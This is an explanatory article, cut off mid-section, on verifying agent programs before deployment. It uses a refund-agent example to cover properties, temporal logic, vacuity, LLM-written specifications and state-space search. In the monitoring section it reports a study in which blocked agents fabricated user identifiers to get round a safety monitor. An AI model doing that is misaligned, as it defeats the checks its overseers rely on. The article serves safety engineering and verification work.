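# Verifying agent programs before they run: model checking, abstract interpretation and theorem proving

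## What it means to verify an agent program before it runs

A software agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out through tools or devices. It might refund a customer, change a setting on a server or move a robot arm. Verifying an agent program before it runs means proving, from the program's text and explicit assumptions about its surroundings, that no run will break a particular rule. The main methods are model checking, abstract interpretation and theorem proving. Computer scientists developed these methods decades ago for ordinary software and hardware, where errors can be disastrous. Cousot (2010), in *Embedded software verification by abstract interpretation*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because code from the older Ariane 4 caused a numerical overflow.

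Agents raise the same worry because many of their actions are hard to undo. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of agents built on large language models, gives the examples of a misconfigured deployment, a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorised payment. A log shows such an action only after it has happened, which may be too late. Verification aims to check for such actions before activation, the moment when the agent program is first allowed to act on real systems.

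### The parts of an agent program

The decision component chooses the next action. It may be hand-written rules, a trained policy (a neural network that maps situations to actions) or a language model. Guard code is ordinary code that checks each proposed action before the program carries it out. Tools are the functions through which the program interacts with the world, such as a payment interface or a database query. The environment is everything beyond the tools, including customers, the employee who approves large refunds and the bank's servers. Because customers' behavior can't be verified, verification uses an environment model, a set of assumptions about what the world, the users and the tools can do to the agent. A proof holds only when those assumptions are true.

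A language-model agent's program can be hard to locate. Barke and Murali (2026) argue in *Agents as Software* that it is now spread across prompts, tools, memory, policies and workflow code rather than contained in one body of source code, and that pieces which look harmless individually can fail in combination. In one of their examples, a prompt instructs the agent to issue refunds, but the agent has no tool for checking whether the returned item has arrived. A reviewer who read only the prompt or only the tools would find nothing wrong. Verifying such an agent therefore requires collecting every piece that can influence an action.

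### A refund agent

The following agent pays refunds for a shop. It is deliberately small.

```
 1  spent := 0
 2  for each request:
 3      read r                      (whole dollars, 1 to 100)
 4      approved := false
 5      if r > 50:
 6          approved := ask_human(r)
 7          if not approved:
 8              reply "no" and go to the next request
 9      if spent + r <= 500:
10          pay(r)
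11          spent := spent + r
12          reply "paid"
13      else:
14          reply "no"
```

The agent's tools are `ask_human`, `pay` and `reply`. The customers and the human approver are part of the environment. The decision component is minimal, because the agent pays whenever the checks on lines 5 to 9 allow it.

A property is a precise statement about all runs of a program, which verification proves or refutes. The shop wants three:

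- **P1:** `spent` never exceeds 500.
- **P2:** the agent never makes a payment above 50 without a human's approval of that request.
- **P3:** every request eventually gets a reply.

Engineers usually write such statements in temporal logic, a notation for what happens always, eventually or before something else. P1 and P2 are safety properties, of the form "something bad never happens", and a run that breaks one of them does so at a definite moment. P3 is a liveness property, of the form "something good eventually happens". A run that breaks P3 has no such moment, because even after an hour of silence the reply may still come. Whether P3 holds also depends on the environment model, since the agent waits on line 6 until the human answers. If the model allows a human who never answers, P3 is false.

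A proof covers only the rule that somebody wrote down, so an agent that refused every request would satisfy all three properties. Barke and Murali give a more harmful example. Their rule requires an agent that has read an email to reply to the sender, unless the address is a no-reply one. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies still satisfies this rule.

### Verification, testing and monitoring

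Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and observing what it does. Each request to the refund agent can go 150 ways, because the agent consults nobody for 50 of the possible amounts, and a human may either approve or refuse each of the other 50. Ten requests therefore allow 150¹⁰ different runs, about 6 × 10²¹. Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes `if spent <= 500` on line 9. No test with five requests or fewer reveals the mistake, since five refunds of 100 come to exactly 500 and only a sixth takes the total to 600. A longer test would easily catch this mistake, but a tester with a thousand clean runs still does not know whether they were long enough or of the right kind.

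In static verification, a person or a tool examines the program text without executing it. In the correct listing, only line 11 raises `spent`, and the agent reaches line 11 only if the comparison on line 9 is true. An argument about those two lines covers every amount and every history, including runs that would be too tedious to set up as tests.

Monitoring means checking the agent while it works. Barke and Murali apply one refund rule both while the agent runs and before. Their monitor follows an agent that looks up order 4821, checks the return policy and then tries to refund 127. The order's return status is "not shipped", so the monitor blocks the payment, and the agent goes back to ask for confirmation of the return. In the static version, an analyser works through the states the agent could be in, rather than following a particular order, and flags any path on which the agent could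 call the refund tool before there is evidence of a return. A warning means that the configuration permits a bad run, even if one never happens.

A monitor can only react to paths that the agent takes. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sorts email into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. The developer adds a drafting step for normal mail but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so normal mail silently stops there. A monitor cannot detect this until a normal email arrives. The paper's tool extracts the graph of steps from the agent's source code and searches it, so it finds the dead end at once and prints the path that leads to it. It handles graphs of up to 5,000 steps in under a second. In 18 workflows the team built, the tool found structural defects in 27%, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. The team acknowledges that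 these figures measure the tool, not how common such faults are in practice.

Monitoring, however, can handle a plan that changes as the agent runs, because a monitor checks each action as it appears. Dantas and colleagues explain that static methods need a finite workflow specified in advance, while a language model makes up its plan as observations come in. But a monitor cannot reason about actions the agent has not yet generated, and blocking bad actions does not make an agent do its job. Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer-service tasks in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents made up user identifiers to get round the check, and the monitor stopped those attempts too, leaving the task unfinished. The monitor enforced properties like P1 and P2, but no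 check covered completion of the task. This is one unreplicated study with two fairly small models, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the figures as very low.

The two approaches combine well because a monitor that can block an action is guard code, which one can verify before activating it. VeriGuard, a Google system in the review, proves a policy correct offline and then uses it to filter the agent's actions at run time.

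### Sound and complete

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier as a procedure V that takes a program P and a property *a*, always finishes, and returns either "true" or "don't know".

- V is **sound** if, whenever V(P, *a*) = "true", P really has the property *a*.
- V is **complete** if, whenever P has the property *a*, V(P, *a*) = "true".

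Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A verifier that returns "don't know" for everything is sound, and one that returns "true" for everything is complete. For safety, soundness matters more, because an unsound "true" may let a faulty agent run, whereas an incomplete verifier only fails to approve some good agents. When a method works on a model of the agent, soundness means only that the method never reports a property as holding when some run in the model violates it.

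"Don't know" can mean that the program is faulty or that the method is too weak to prove it correct. A counterexample is a concrete run that breaks the property, so it shows that the program is faulty. For the version with the slip on line 9, six approved requests for 100 each are a counterexample to P1, and a programmer can replay them. A false alarm is a reported violation that no real run can produce.

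The tool of Xavier and colleagues shows how false alarms arise. To check that a human step precedes every use of a sensitive tool, it deletes the human steps from the workflow graph and searches for a path from the start to that tool. Any path it finds avoids the human. In the refund agent, deleting the step on line 6 still leaves a path from reading `r` to `pay`. Treating this path as a violation of P2 would be a false alarm, because the agent takes it only for amounts of 50 or less, which P2 permits. The graph contains no amounts, so the search gives the same result for a refund of 20 as for one of 90.

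The vocabulary of verification can be misleading. In lecture slides from the University of Washington, verification returns "might be wrong" or "is right", while linting, a quick check for suspicious code familiar to most programmers, returns "is wrong" or "might be right". According to a talk abstract at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, researchers who analyse running programs often call a method sound if it warns only of true bugs, whereas in static analysis the word means that the method catches all of them. The same abstract warns that analyses that are sound for a restricted version of a programming language are typically not sound for the full language. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto on static analysis, describes the common expectation that a sound result covers all possible executions, but many everyday tools do not meet it. It therefore helps to ask which language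 and assumptions a claim of soundness covers.

### Rice's theorem

No verifier can be sound, complete and automatic for every program. Rice (1953) proved the underlying result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In modern terms, if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

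The proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No method answers it in all cases. If some method H did, one could write a program Q that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Q then runs forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When Q is given its own text, it halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

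Now suppose someone had a method D that decides, for every program, whether it can ever pay out more than 500. Take any program A and any input *i*, and write a new program T:

1. Run A on *i*, with the payment tool disconnected.
2. Pay 501.

If A halts on *i*, T reaches its second step and breaks the limit. If A runs forever, T never pays anything. Applying D to the text of T would therefore reveal whether A halts on *i*, without running T. No method can do that for every A and *i*, so D cannot exist either.

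The same argument works for properties of a program's behavior that have nothing to do with money. Let N be a program that runs forever and does nothing, and choose a program B that has the property if and only if N lacks it. Let T run A on *i* silently and then behave like B. T behaves like B if A halts on *i* and like N if it does not, so a method for deciding the property would again solve the halting problem.

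Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out verifying a particular agent. Rice himself wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Cousot and colleagues make this precise. They show that, under two mild conditions, a sound verifier can be complete only if every property it handles is trivial, meaning true of all programs or of none. It also follows from their argument that if a sound verifier misses a true property of some program Q, adding a line that returns "true" for exactly that program and property improves the verifier and keeps it sound. So for every correct program, there is a sound verifier that can verify it. However, somebody must first find out that Q has the property, and for a badly tangled program that may be the whole difficulty.

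Rice's theorem is about methods that must work on every program. A developer has a much easier task, because they can write the agent so that the proof is short. In the refund agent, for example, a single comparison guards the only line that raises `spent`. The shop can also refuse to activate any agent for which the verifier returns "don't know". The developer will then have to rewrite some agents because the verifier is incomplete, but the guarantee still holds.

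The three methods involve different trade-offs, much as Cousot describes them. Model checking needs a finite model of the program or a limit on how far it searches. Abstract interpretation always finishes and covers every run, but it can raise false alarms. Theorem proving needs someone to supply invariants, which are statements that are true at the start and that every step keeps true.

In 2010 human experts wrote the invariants, work that Cousot called complex, error-prone and very costly. Language models now do part of this work. Dantas and colleagues describe systems in which a model writes a program and its invariants in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier checks them before the program compiles. One such system, DafnyPro, produces correct proofs for 86% of a standard set of problems. A wrong invariant does little harm in these systems because the verifier rejects it.

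### Fixed rules, frozen models and agents that change

How far a proof reaches depends on what sits in the decision component and on whether it stays the same after activation.

The refund agent as printed consists of fixed rules. An analyst can read every line that affects a payment, and the program that runs next month will be the same one they analysed today.

The shop might instead use a language model to propose the amount `r` based on the customer's message, and keep lines 4 to 14 as guard code. If the model's parameters no longer change, it is a frozen learned component. The program is still a fixed object, but part of it now consists of a vast number of parameters from which nobody can read off a rule, and the model may output different amounts for the same message on different days. The properties one can prove then depend heavily on how much the guard code guarantees whatever amount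 the model outputs.

An adaptive agent is one whose program, parameters, memory or tools change after activation in ways that alter its behaviour. Retraining the model on last month's requests would make the refund agent adaptive, as would adding a new payment tool. Even with frozen parameters, the agent would be adaptive if the model consulted a file of notes from past conversations before proposing an amount. The variable `spent` also changes after activation, but it does not make the agent adaptive, because the listing fixes how it changes and an analysis of the listing covers each value it can take. Barke and Murali count adaptation among the few areas where ideas from ordinary software do not fully apply to agents. An agent may revise its memory, plans, instructions or generated code while it runs, and the agent in use is then no longer the one the proof covers. For workflows that change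 during a run, Xavier and colleagues suggest either verifying again after the change or making the workflow impossible to change.

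## Settling the program, the environment and the property

Before running a verification tool, somebody has to decide which artefact to analyse, what to assume about its environment and how to state the rule. The tool takes these choices as given, so if any of them is wrong, it can return a valid proof about something other than the agent the shop is about to activate.

### Which artefact to verify

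For the refund agent, the program to verify could be its source code, a graph of its workflow, a single plan, or a hand-written model.

Source code is closest to what runs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a tool that runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine and explores every possible execution. This leaves no separate model that could differ from the program, though the search is typically much slower. But a proof about the listing leaves out whatever the listing calls. P1 concerns only the variable `spent`, so it still holds in two cases where the shop can pay out too much. If the payment tool times out and retries after the bank has already made the transfer, the customer receives the refund twice but `spent` rises only once. If the server crashes and restarts the program, line 1 resets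 `spent` to 0 and the agent can pay out another 500.

A workflow graph records the order of the steps but not the data. It can show that every path to `pay` first reads a request, but it can't express P1 because it doesn't include `spent`. It also doesn't show whether the code inside each step does what the step's label suggests.

A plan is the sequence of actions that an agent intends to take for one task, such as `ask_human(80)`, `pay(80)`, `reply`. Checking a plan takes little computation because it is short and finite, but the result covers only that plan, and the next customer's request produces a new one to check. Dantas and colleagues point out that agents that alternate between written reasoning and actions have no complete plan to check until the model has generated the whole sequence.

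A hand-made model describes the agent in the verification tool's own language, usually with much of the detail removed. It can make a large system small enough to analyse, but somebody still has to show that the program behaves like the model. If the code contains the slip from the previous section, `if spent <= 500` on line 9, a modeller who knows what the line is meant to do will probably write the correct comparison into the model, which will then satisfy P1 even though the program doesn't.

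With language-model agents, the record of a run can be ambiguous. Barke and Murali consider the rule that an agent may not acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. Suppose an agent acquires a resource and hands the work to a sub-agent. One way of logging the run puts the parent's release before the sub-agent starts, and another puts it after the sub-agent finishes. The run satisfies the rule only in the first log. The way real runs are translated into logged events must therefore be defined as exactly as the rule.

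### What to assume about the environment

Developers rarely document all their assumptions about a program's inputs, according to *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021), and a missing assumption can make verification fail on behaviour that would never occur. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue against addressing this with a detailed model of the customers, the approver and the bank, because such a model can never be exact. They instead let the environment do anything and verify only what the agent chooses.

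Their method applies to agents with explicit beliefs. A belief here is an entry in the program's memory, such as "the area is empty", which the program updates from its sensors. The analyst first reads the program to list every perception it can receive. A model checker for belief-based agents then tries all combinations of those perceptions, including some that may never occur in the real world. The property also changes to describe the agent's beliefs. "Nothing bad ever happens" becomes "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening", and "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened".

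In one example, a robot searches a collapsed building. Researchers verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. This property holds even if the robot leaves someone behind because its sensors missed a person under rubble. If we also assume that the sensors detect every person and the motors work, it follows by ordinary logic that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. Engineers can then look for evidence about the sensors separately.

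Fisher and colleagues defend the narrower claim by comparing the agent with a human operator, whom we call safe if they take account of the information they have and competently choose the safest option. The method also separates an agent that knowingly causes harm from one that was misinformed. Separating the two is sensible, but an agent that cannot notice danger never knowingly chooses it, so somebody also has to examine how accurate the agent's beliefs are. Fisher and colleagues list this as a separate task and leave it aside. The method also needs beliefs that an analyst can read, and they regard neural networks as too opaque for this.

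In the refund agent, `spent` and `approved` correspond to beliefs, and the amount `r` and the human's answer are the perceptions. P1 still holds if both perceptions vary freely. Barring numerical overflow, it holds even for amounts outside the range of 1 to 100, because line 9 checks the new total before line 11 stores it. However, a request for −100 would lower `spent` without necessarily bringing any money back, and the agent could then pay out more than 500 in all. The shop therefore needs amounts to be positive to keep total payouts within 500, even though P1 holds without that assumption. P2 also holds, in the sense that `approved` is true at every payment above 50. But `approved` would also be true if the approver clicked "yes" without reading, or if a customer had stolen the approver's password.

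P3 fails because the human may never answer. It holds if we assume that every call to `ask_human` and every call to `pay` eventually returns. Without the assumption about `pay`, the agent could hang on line 10. With both assumptions, every path from line 3 to the next request passes through a reply.

Fisher and colleagues had the same difficulty with a second robot, which lifts rubble until its sensors report that the trapped person is clear. They could not prove that the robot eventually believes the person is free, because the sensors may never report this. They did prove it by assuming that whenever the robot sets out to free someone, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

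Another option is to weaken the property. For a satellite whose thrusters might fail beyond repair, the property proved was that eventually either the satellite always believes it is on its path or it has informed ground control of a problem. The failed proofs were also useful. One revealed that the satellite could try to go to two places at once if a request to move arrived while it was recovering its path.

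The shop could also change the program to treat an hour without a reply from the approver as a refusal. P3 would then depend on a clock and the payment tool, and no longer on the approver.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends finding the weakest assumptions that guarantee the property, and choosing ones that the system can check efficiently while it runs. "The human eventually answers" is a poor assumption by this standard, because a monitor can never rule out a later answer. "The human answers within an hour" is stronger, but a monitor can detect when it fails. Detecting the failure matters because a proof gives no guarantee once the real environment falls outside the model, as Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) note in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*. When the monitor detects a failure, the agent can still stop and hand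 over to a person.

### Writing the property in temporal logic

The most common notation for properties of agents is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a formula is true or false at each position in the sequence. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written `->`), it has operators for time:

- `G p` ("always p"): p is true now and at every later position.
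- `F p` ("eventually p"): p is true now or at some later position.
- `X p` ("next p"): p is true at the next position.
- `p U q` ("p until q"): q is true now or later, and p is true at every position before that.

Many authors write □ for `G` and ◇ for `F`. A program satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the start of every run. The shop's properties become:

```
P1:  G (spent <= 500)
P2:  G ((paying and r > 50) -> approved)
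P3:  G (request -> F reply)
```

Here `paying` is true when the agent calls `pay`, `request` when it has just read a new request, and `reply` when it replies.

Small differences in a formula can change which agents satisfy it. Someone might read P2 as "no large payment until there is an approval" and write `(not (paying and r > 50)) U approved`. This formula is too weak, because an agent that gets one approval on Monday and then pays every large request for the rest of the week without asking satisfies it. It is also too strong, because `U` requires that the approval eventually comes, so an agent whose approver refuses everything violates the formula even though nothing bad has happened.

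P3 also has a gap, because any later reply satisfies `F reply`. An agent that ignored every second customer could satisfy P3 by answering the ones in between. This doesn't affect the printed listing, where the agent always replies before it reads the next request. An agent that handles several requests at a time would need numbered requests and replies, with one formula for each number.

The notation also lets us define safety and liveness more precisely. A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so irreversibly after finitely many steps. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the property holds. Guard code can therefore enforce P1 and P2 by blocking an action, but blocking alone cannot enforce P3. Unlike a run in LTL, a plan ends, so Dantas and colleagues evaluate formulas on it as a finite sequence. "Eventually" then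 means by the last step, so a plan that ends without a reply has broken P3.

Some rules need a richer logic. Barke and Murali list a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which needs a probabilistic logic, and a requirement that an output not depend on text from an untrusted source, which needs a logic that compares several runs. The basic terms of a formula can also depend on fallible judgments. If the shop refunds only damaged goods and a model judges the damage from a photograph, a proof can show that the agent refunds only goods the model called damaged, but not that the goods were actually damaged.

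### Rules that hold because nothing happens

If the programmer leaves out a zero on line 9 and writes `if spent + r <= 50`, the agent refuses every refund above 50, even after a human has approved it. P1 holds because `spent` never passes 50, and P3 holds on the same assumptions as before. P2 also holds, but only because the agent never makes a payment that P2 covers. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Hardware engineers ran into it early. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the problem to Beatty and Bryant, who in 1994 called it "antecedent failure", the antecedent being the "if" part of a rule.

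The test is to ask the verifier to prove the opposite of what one hopes to see. For P2, this is `G (not (paying and r > 50))`, which says that the agent never makes a large payment. If the verifier proves it, P2 held vacuously. A counterexample would be a run in which a customer asks for 80, a human approves and the agent pays. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip designs, calls such a run an "interesting witness" because it shows the rule being applied. The same test works for other parts of a formula. One replaces a part with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, and if the formula still holds, that part made no difference. Replacing `approved` with "false" in P2 gives the formula above. The test takes only roughly one more verification run for each part of the formula.

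An environment model can also make a property vacuous. If it allows only requests of 50 or less, P2 is vacuous even for a correct agent. If the assumptions contradict each other, no run satisfies them all, and every property holds "under the assumptions", so it is worth having the verifier produce at least one run that meets them. Tests can be vacuous too. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) checks individual runs for vacuity. By its definition, a test suite with no refund above 50 would pass P2 without testing it.

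Commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as standard, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the hand-written checks and test suites around most language-model agents have no equivalent. Developers of those agents have to write the vacuity checks themselves.

### Having a language model write the formula

Few shop owners can write LTL, but they could use a language model to translate their requirements. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field, and report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations are semantically correct on one benchmark. They also cite an F1 score of 96.3% for GPT-5 on checking plans, which is a different task from translation. F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives found.

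The lower figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which gave models a description of a planning task, such as stacking blocks, and asked for a problem file in PDDL, the standard language for automated planners. The file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. An algorithm then checked whether the file described the same task as a reference file, allowing for different names and for goals written in different ways. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were valid PDDL and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. The 34.2% is for a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on the benchmark's own data. The range therefore comes from two models on one test with three toy domains. Many of the errors came from models adding object types that the domains didn't have.

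The 96.3% comes from *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 translated each plan into a small state machine and an LTL formula, and a model checker decided whether the plan was valid. The score measures how often that verdict was right, but a poor translation can still give the right verdict. Ramani and colleagues found several translations that passed verification without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do. The score also excludes the 6.87% of cases in which the output gave no verdict. GPT-5 scored 99.65% when it judged the plans itself, so the formal step made the verdicts slightly worse on this data. The formal step does produce a model and a formula that a person can inspect, but these are useful only if someone inspects them.

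Newer models have surpassed the Planetarium figures. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium problems per setting and let them repair their files after feedback. GPT-4.1-mini matched the reference task in 26.7% of cases, or 41.7% when it was given a worked example. GPT-5.5 reached 93.2% and 98.3%, and Opus 4.7 reached 100% in both settings. Repair added little to the strong models' scores, which were nearly as high on the first attempt. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so some of its problems may have been in the models' training data, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

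Results on less familiar material are harder to interpret. In problems with numbers and durations, Rosa and colleagues found that the same two strong models matched the reference file only 6.7% to 25% of the time, while 93% to 100% of their files passed every check that needs no reference. The comparison with the reference is strict, and a file that fails it may still describe the task faithfully, so the true rate of faithful translations lies somewhere between these two ranges.

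Accuracy also depends on how much help a model receives. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, supplied the rules and the objects and asked only for the goal. Six models from 2025 each got 92% to 96% of 90 informally written goals right. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary provided, so the correct response was to decline, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of those 45. This error is especially serious for a safety rule, because the owner receives a formula that looks right but means something else. Most benchmarks do not test how models deal with vocabulary. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium fixes the domain in advance and that PlanBench, the source of Ramani and colleagues' plans, spells out what each action requires and does.

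Results are worse for temporal logic, the language of P1 to P3. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gave models a requirement and a fixed list of propositions. GPT-4o produced an equivalent formula 8.3% of the time, or 14.7% with five examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 15.4% of the time. The main failure was using propositions that weren't on the list. Both models date from 2024, and given the results on Planetarium, current ones would probably do far better.

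Asking a second model to check the translation is a weak safeguard. Rosa and colleagues found that a language-model critic agreed with their own judgement on 13 of 24 translations. The critic accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. Some systems instead ask the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, which Dantas and colleagues say reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

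A shop owner who can't read LTL can judge examples. Someone writes down a few short runs, the owner marks each as allowed or forbidden, and a program evaluates the formula on them. For example, in one run a human approves a refund of 80, the agent pays it, and the agent then pays the next customer 90 without asking. An owner would forbid this run, but the "until" version of P2 allows it, so this one example exposes the mistake.

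## Model checking: searching every reachable state

A model checker decides whether a property holds by visiting every state the program can reach. If the number of states is finite and the computer can store them all, the search needs no human guidance and ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) chose model checking for this reason in *Model checking agent programming languages*. They argue that theorem proving usually takes an expert, whereas model checking mostly takes computing time and memory.

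### Building the state graph

A state records everything about the program at one moment: the point it has reached and the value of each variable. The refund agent's listing has five points worth distinguishing:

- *read*: about to read a request (line 3)
- *ask*: about to ask the human (line 6)
- *test*: about to compare the new total with 500 (line 9)
- *pay*: about to pay and update `spent` (lines 10 and 11)
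- *reply*: about to reply to the customer (lines 8, 12 and 14)

The variable `r` has 100 possible values, `spent` has 501 and `approved` has two, so there are at most 5 × 100 × 501 × 2 = 501,000 states.

The model checker starts from the initial state and works out every state that could come next. One hundred states can follow *read*, one for each amount a customer might request. Two can follow *ask*, because the human may approve or refuse. If the environment model allows a human who never answers, *ask* also has a step back to itself. Only one state can follow *test*, because the values of `spent` and `r` determine the result of the comparison. The checker stores each new state, works out what can follow it, and stops when it finds no new states. The states and the steps between them form the state graph.

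The program never reaches many of the 501,000 states. For example, the agent is never at *pay* with `r` at 90 and `spent` at 450. The figure also depends on P1, the property that `spent` stays between 0 and 500. The checker doesn't rely on P1, because it stores whatever totals the program produces. If the program could reach a total of 501, the checker would store that state too.

### Turning the property into an automaton

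The checker looks for a run that breaks the property. It negates the property and converts the result into an automaton, a small machine that moves between its own states as it reads a run. For P1 the automaton has two states, "fine" and "broken", and it moves to "broken" when `spent` is above 500.

P2 needs more care. The formula in the previous section, `G ((paying and r > 50) -> approved)`, refers to the program's own variable `approved`, so it is only as good as the code that sets this variable. A safer version refers to what the human did. Let `yes` be true at the moment a human approves a request, and `large_pay` at the moment the agent pays more than 50:

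```
P2:  G (request -> (G (not large_pay)  or  ((not large_pay) U yes)))
```

In words, once the agent has read a request, it makes no large payment until a human says yes, and if nobody ever does, it makes none at all. The automaton for the negation has three states:

- **Closed:** nobody has approved anything since the agent last read a request. The automaton starts here. A `yes` takes it to "open" and a large payment takes it to "broken".
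- **Open:** a human has approved the current request. The next request takes the automaton back to "closed".
- **Broken:** the run has violated P2, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

P3 is `G (request -> F reply)`, so a violation is a request that never gets a reply, and no finite part of a run can establish that. The automaton that detects violations has two states, "idle" and "waiting". When the agent reads a request, the automaton may stay in "idle" or move to "waiting", and from "waiting" it can continue only while there is no reply. A run breaks P3 if the automaton can stay in "waiting" forever. This is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if it can pass through a marked state (here "waiting") infinitely often.

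### Searching the product

The checker now runs the program and the automaton side by side. Each state of this combination, called the product, is a pair, such as "the agent is at *pay* with `r` = 80, `spent` = 0 and `approved` true, and the automaton is in 'open'". One pair leads to another if the program can take the step and the automaton can follow it. Most checkers build the product as they search, so they can stop at the first violation.

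For a safety property, the checker searches for a reachable pair in which the automaton is in the "broken" state. If it finds one, it traces the steps back to the start and prints them as a counterexample. If no such pair exists, the property holds in every run of the model.

For a liveness property, the checker searches for a reachable cycle that passes through a marked state. This is enough because the product is finite, so an infinite run must keep returning to some of the same pairs. The counterexample is a path to the cycle followed by the cycle itself. If the human may never answer, the checker refutes P3 with a run in which the agent reads a request for 80, asks the human, and then takes the step from *ask* to itself forever. To rule this out, the shop can check the longer formula "if every question eventually gets an answer, then P3". The negation now requires a run in which every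 question gets an answer but some request gets no reply, so the cycle at *ask* no longer counts. However, the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

### A fault and its counterexample

Suppose a programmer wants to bother the human less often. They set `approved` to false once at the start, rather than for every request, and have the agent ask only when `approved` is false:

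```
 1  spent := 0;  approved := false
 2  for each request:
 3      read r
 5      if r > 50 and not approved:
 6          approved := ask_human(r)
```

The remaining lines stay the same. The model checker finds this run:

| What happens | `r` | `spent` | `approved` | Automaton for P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a request for 80 | 80 | 0 | false | closed |
| The human approves it | 80 | 0 | true | open |
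| The agent pays 80 | 80 | 80 | true | open |
| The agent replies and reads a request for 90 | 90 | 80 | true | closed |
| The agent pays 90 without asking | 90 | 170 | true | broken |

Any two amounts above 50 would work. In the last row, `approved` is still true from the first customer. The formula from the previous section therefore holds for the faulty program, and a checker given that formula would have reported a proof. The version with `yes` catches the fault because it doesn't depend on the variable that the programmer mishandled.

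### State explosion

A computer can search 501,000 states in moments. But if the shop runs three refund agents side by side, each with its own budget, the whole system has a state for every combination of the agents' states, up to 501,000³, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁷. At a million states per second, the search would take around 4,000 years. This growth is called state explosion.

The agent's environment also adds states to search. Louise Dennis, who developed the previous section's belief-based method with Fisher and colleagues, measured this on a small cruise control agent. The agent can receive four facts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. When Dennis allowed any of the 16 combinations of these facts to arrive each time the agent acted, proving one property took 4,906 states and 32 minutes. Dennis then assumed that drivers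 accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once, which cut the search to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes.

The saving depends on the assumptions being true. Dennis removed the part of the program that overrode a driver who accelerated unsafely. The new version violated the property in the unrestricted environment but still passed under the assumptions. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, a monitor detected that the assumption had failed.

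### A model with 20 states

A better way to make the search smaller is to leave out whatever the property doesn't depend on. P2 depends on whether a payment is large, but not on its exact amount or on the total spent so far. A model for P2 can therefore replace `r` with "small" or "large", drop `spent`, and let the budget test on line 9 either pass or fail. This model has 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, so its product with the three-state automaton has at most 60. Three such agents together have only 20³ = 8,000 states.

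A proof of P2 in the small model also holds for the real agent. Replacing each amount in any real run with "small" or "large" and deleting the totals gives a run of the small model, because the model allows either outcome of the budget test. Requests, approvals and large payments occur at the same steps in both runs, so if the real run broke P2, the model's run would too. The small model is an over-approximation, meaning it includes every real behaviour and some impossible ones.

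The small model can't prove P1 because it includes impossible runs. Without `spent`, it cannot express the property, and in some of its runs the budget test succeeds every time, so the agent pays out forever. The impossible runs also make the model unreliable for the vacuity test in the previous section. If the programmer writes 50 instead of 500 on line 9, the real agent never makes a large payment, but the model still has a run that includes one. A witness from a simplified model is valid only if somebody can replay it on the real program.

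Counterexamples need the same check. In the faulty version, the small model returns "large, approved, paid; large, paid". Filling in 80 and 90 gives a total of 170, which is within the budget, so the real program can do this. But suppose the correct program also contained a leftover branch that paid without asking whenever `spent` was above 500. The real agent never takes this branch, but the small model doesn't track the total, so the search would report a violation. The remedy is to add a yes-or-no variable for "`spent` is above 500" and search again. This takes 40 states, far fewer than tracking all 501 totals would require, and is enough to prove P1, since the agent raises `spent` only after checking that the new total is at most 500. Tools can automate this loop of searching, replaying and adding facts, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

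### Three ways of searching further

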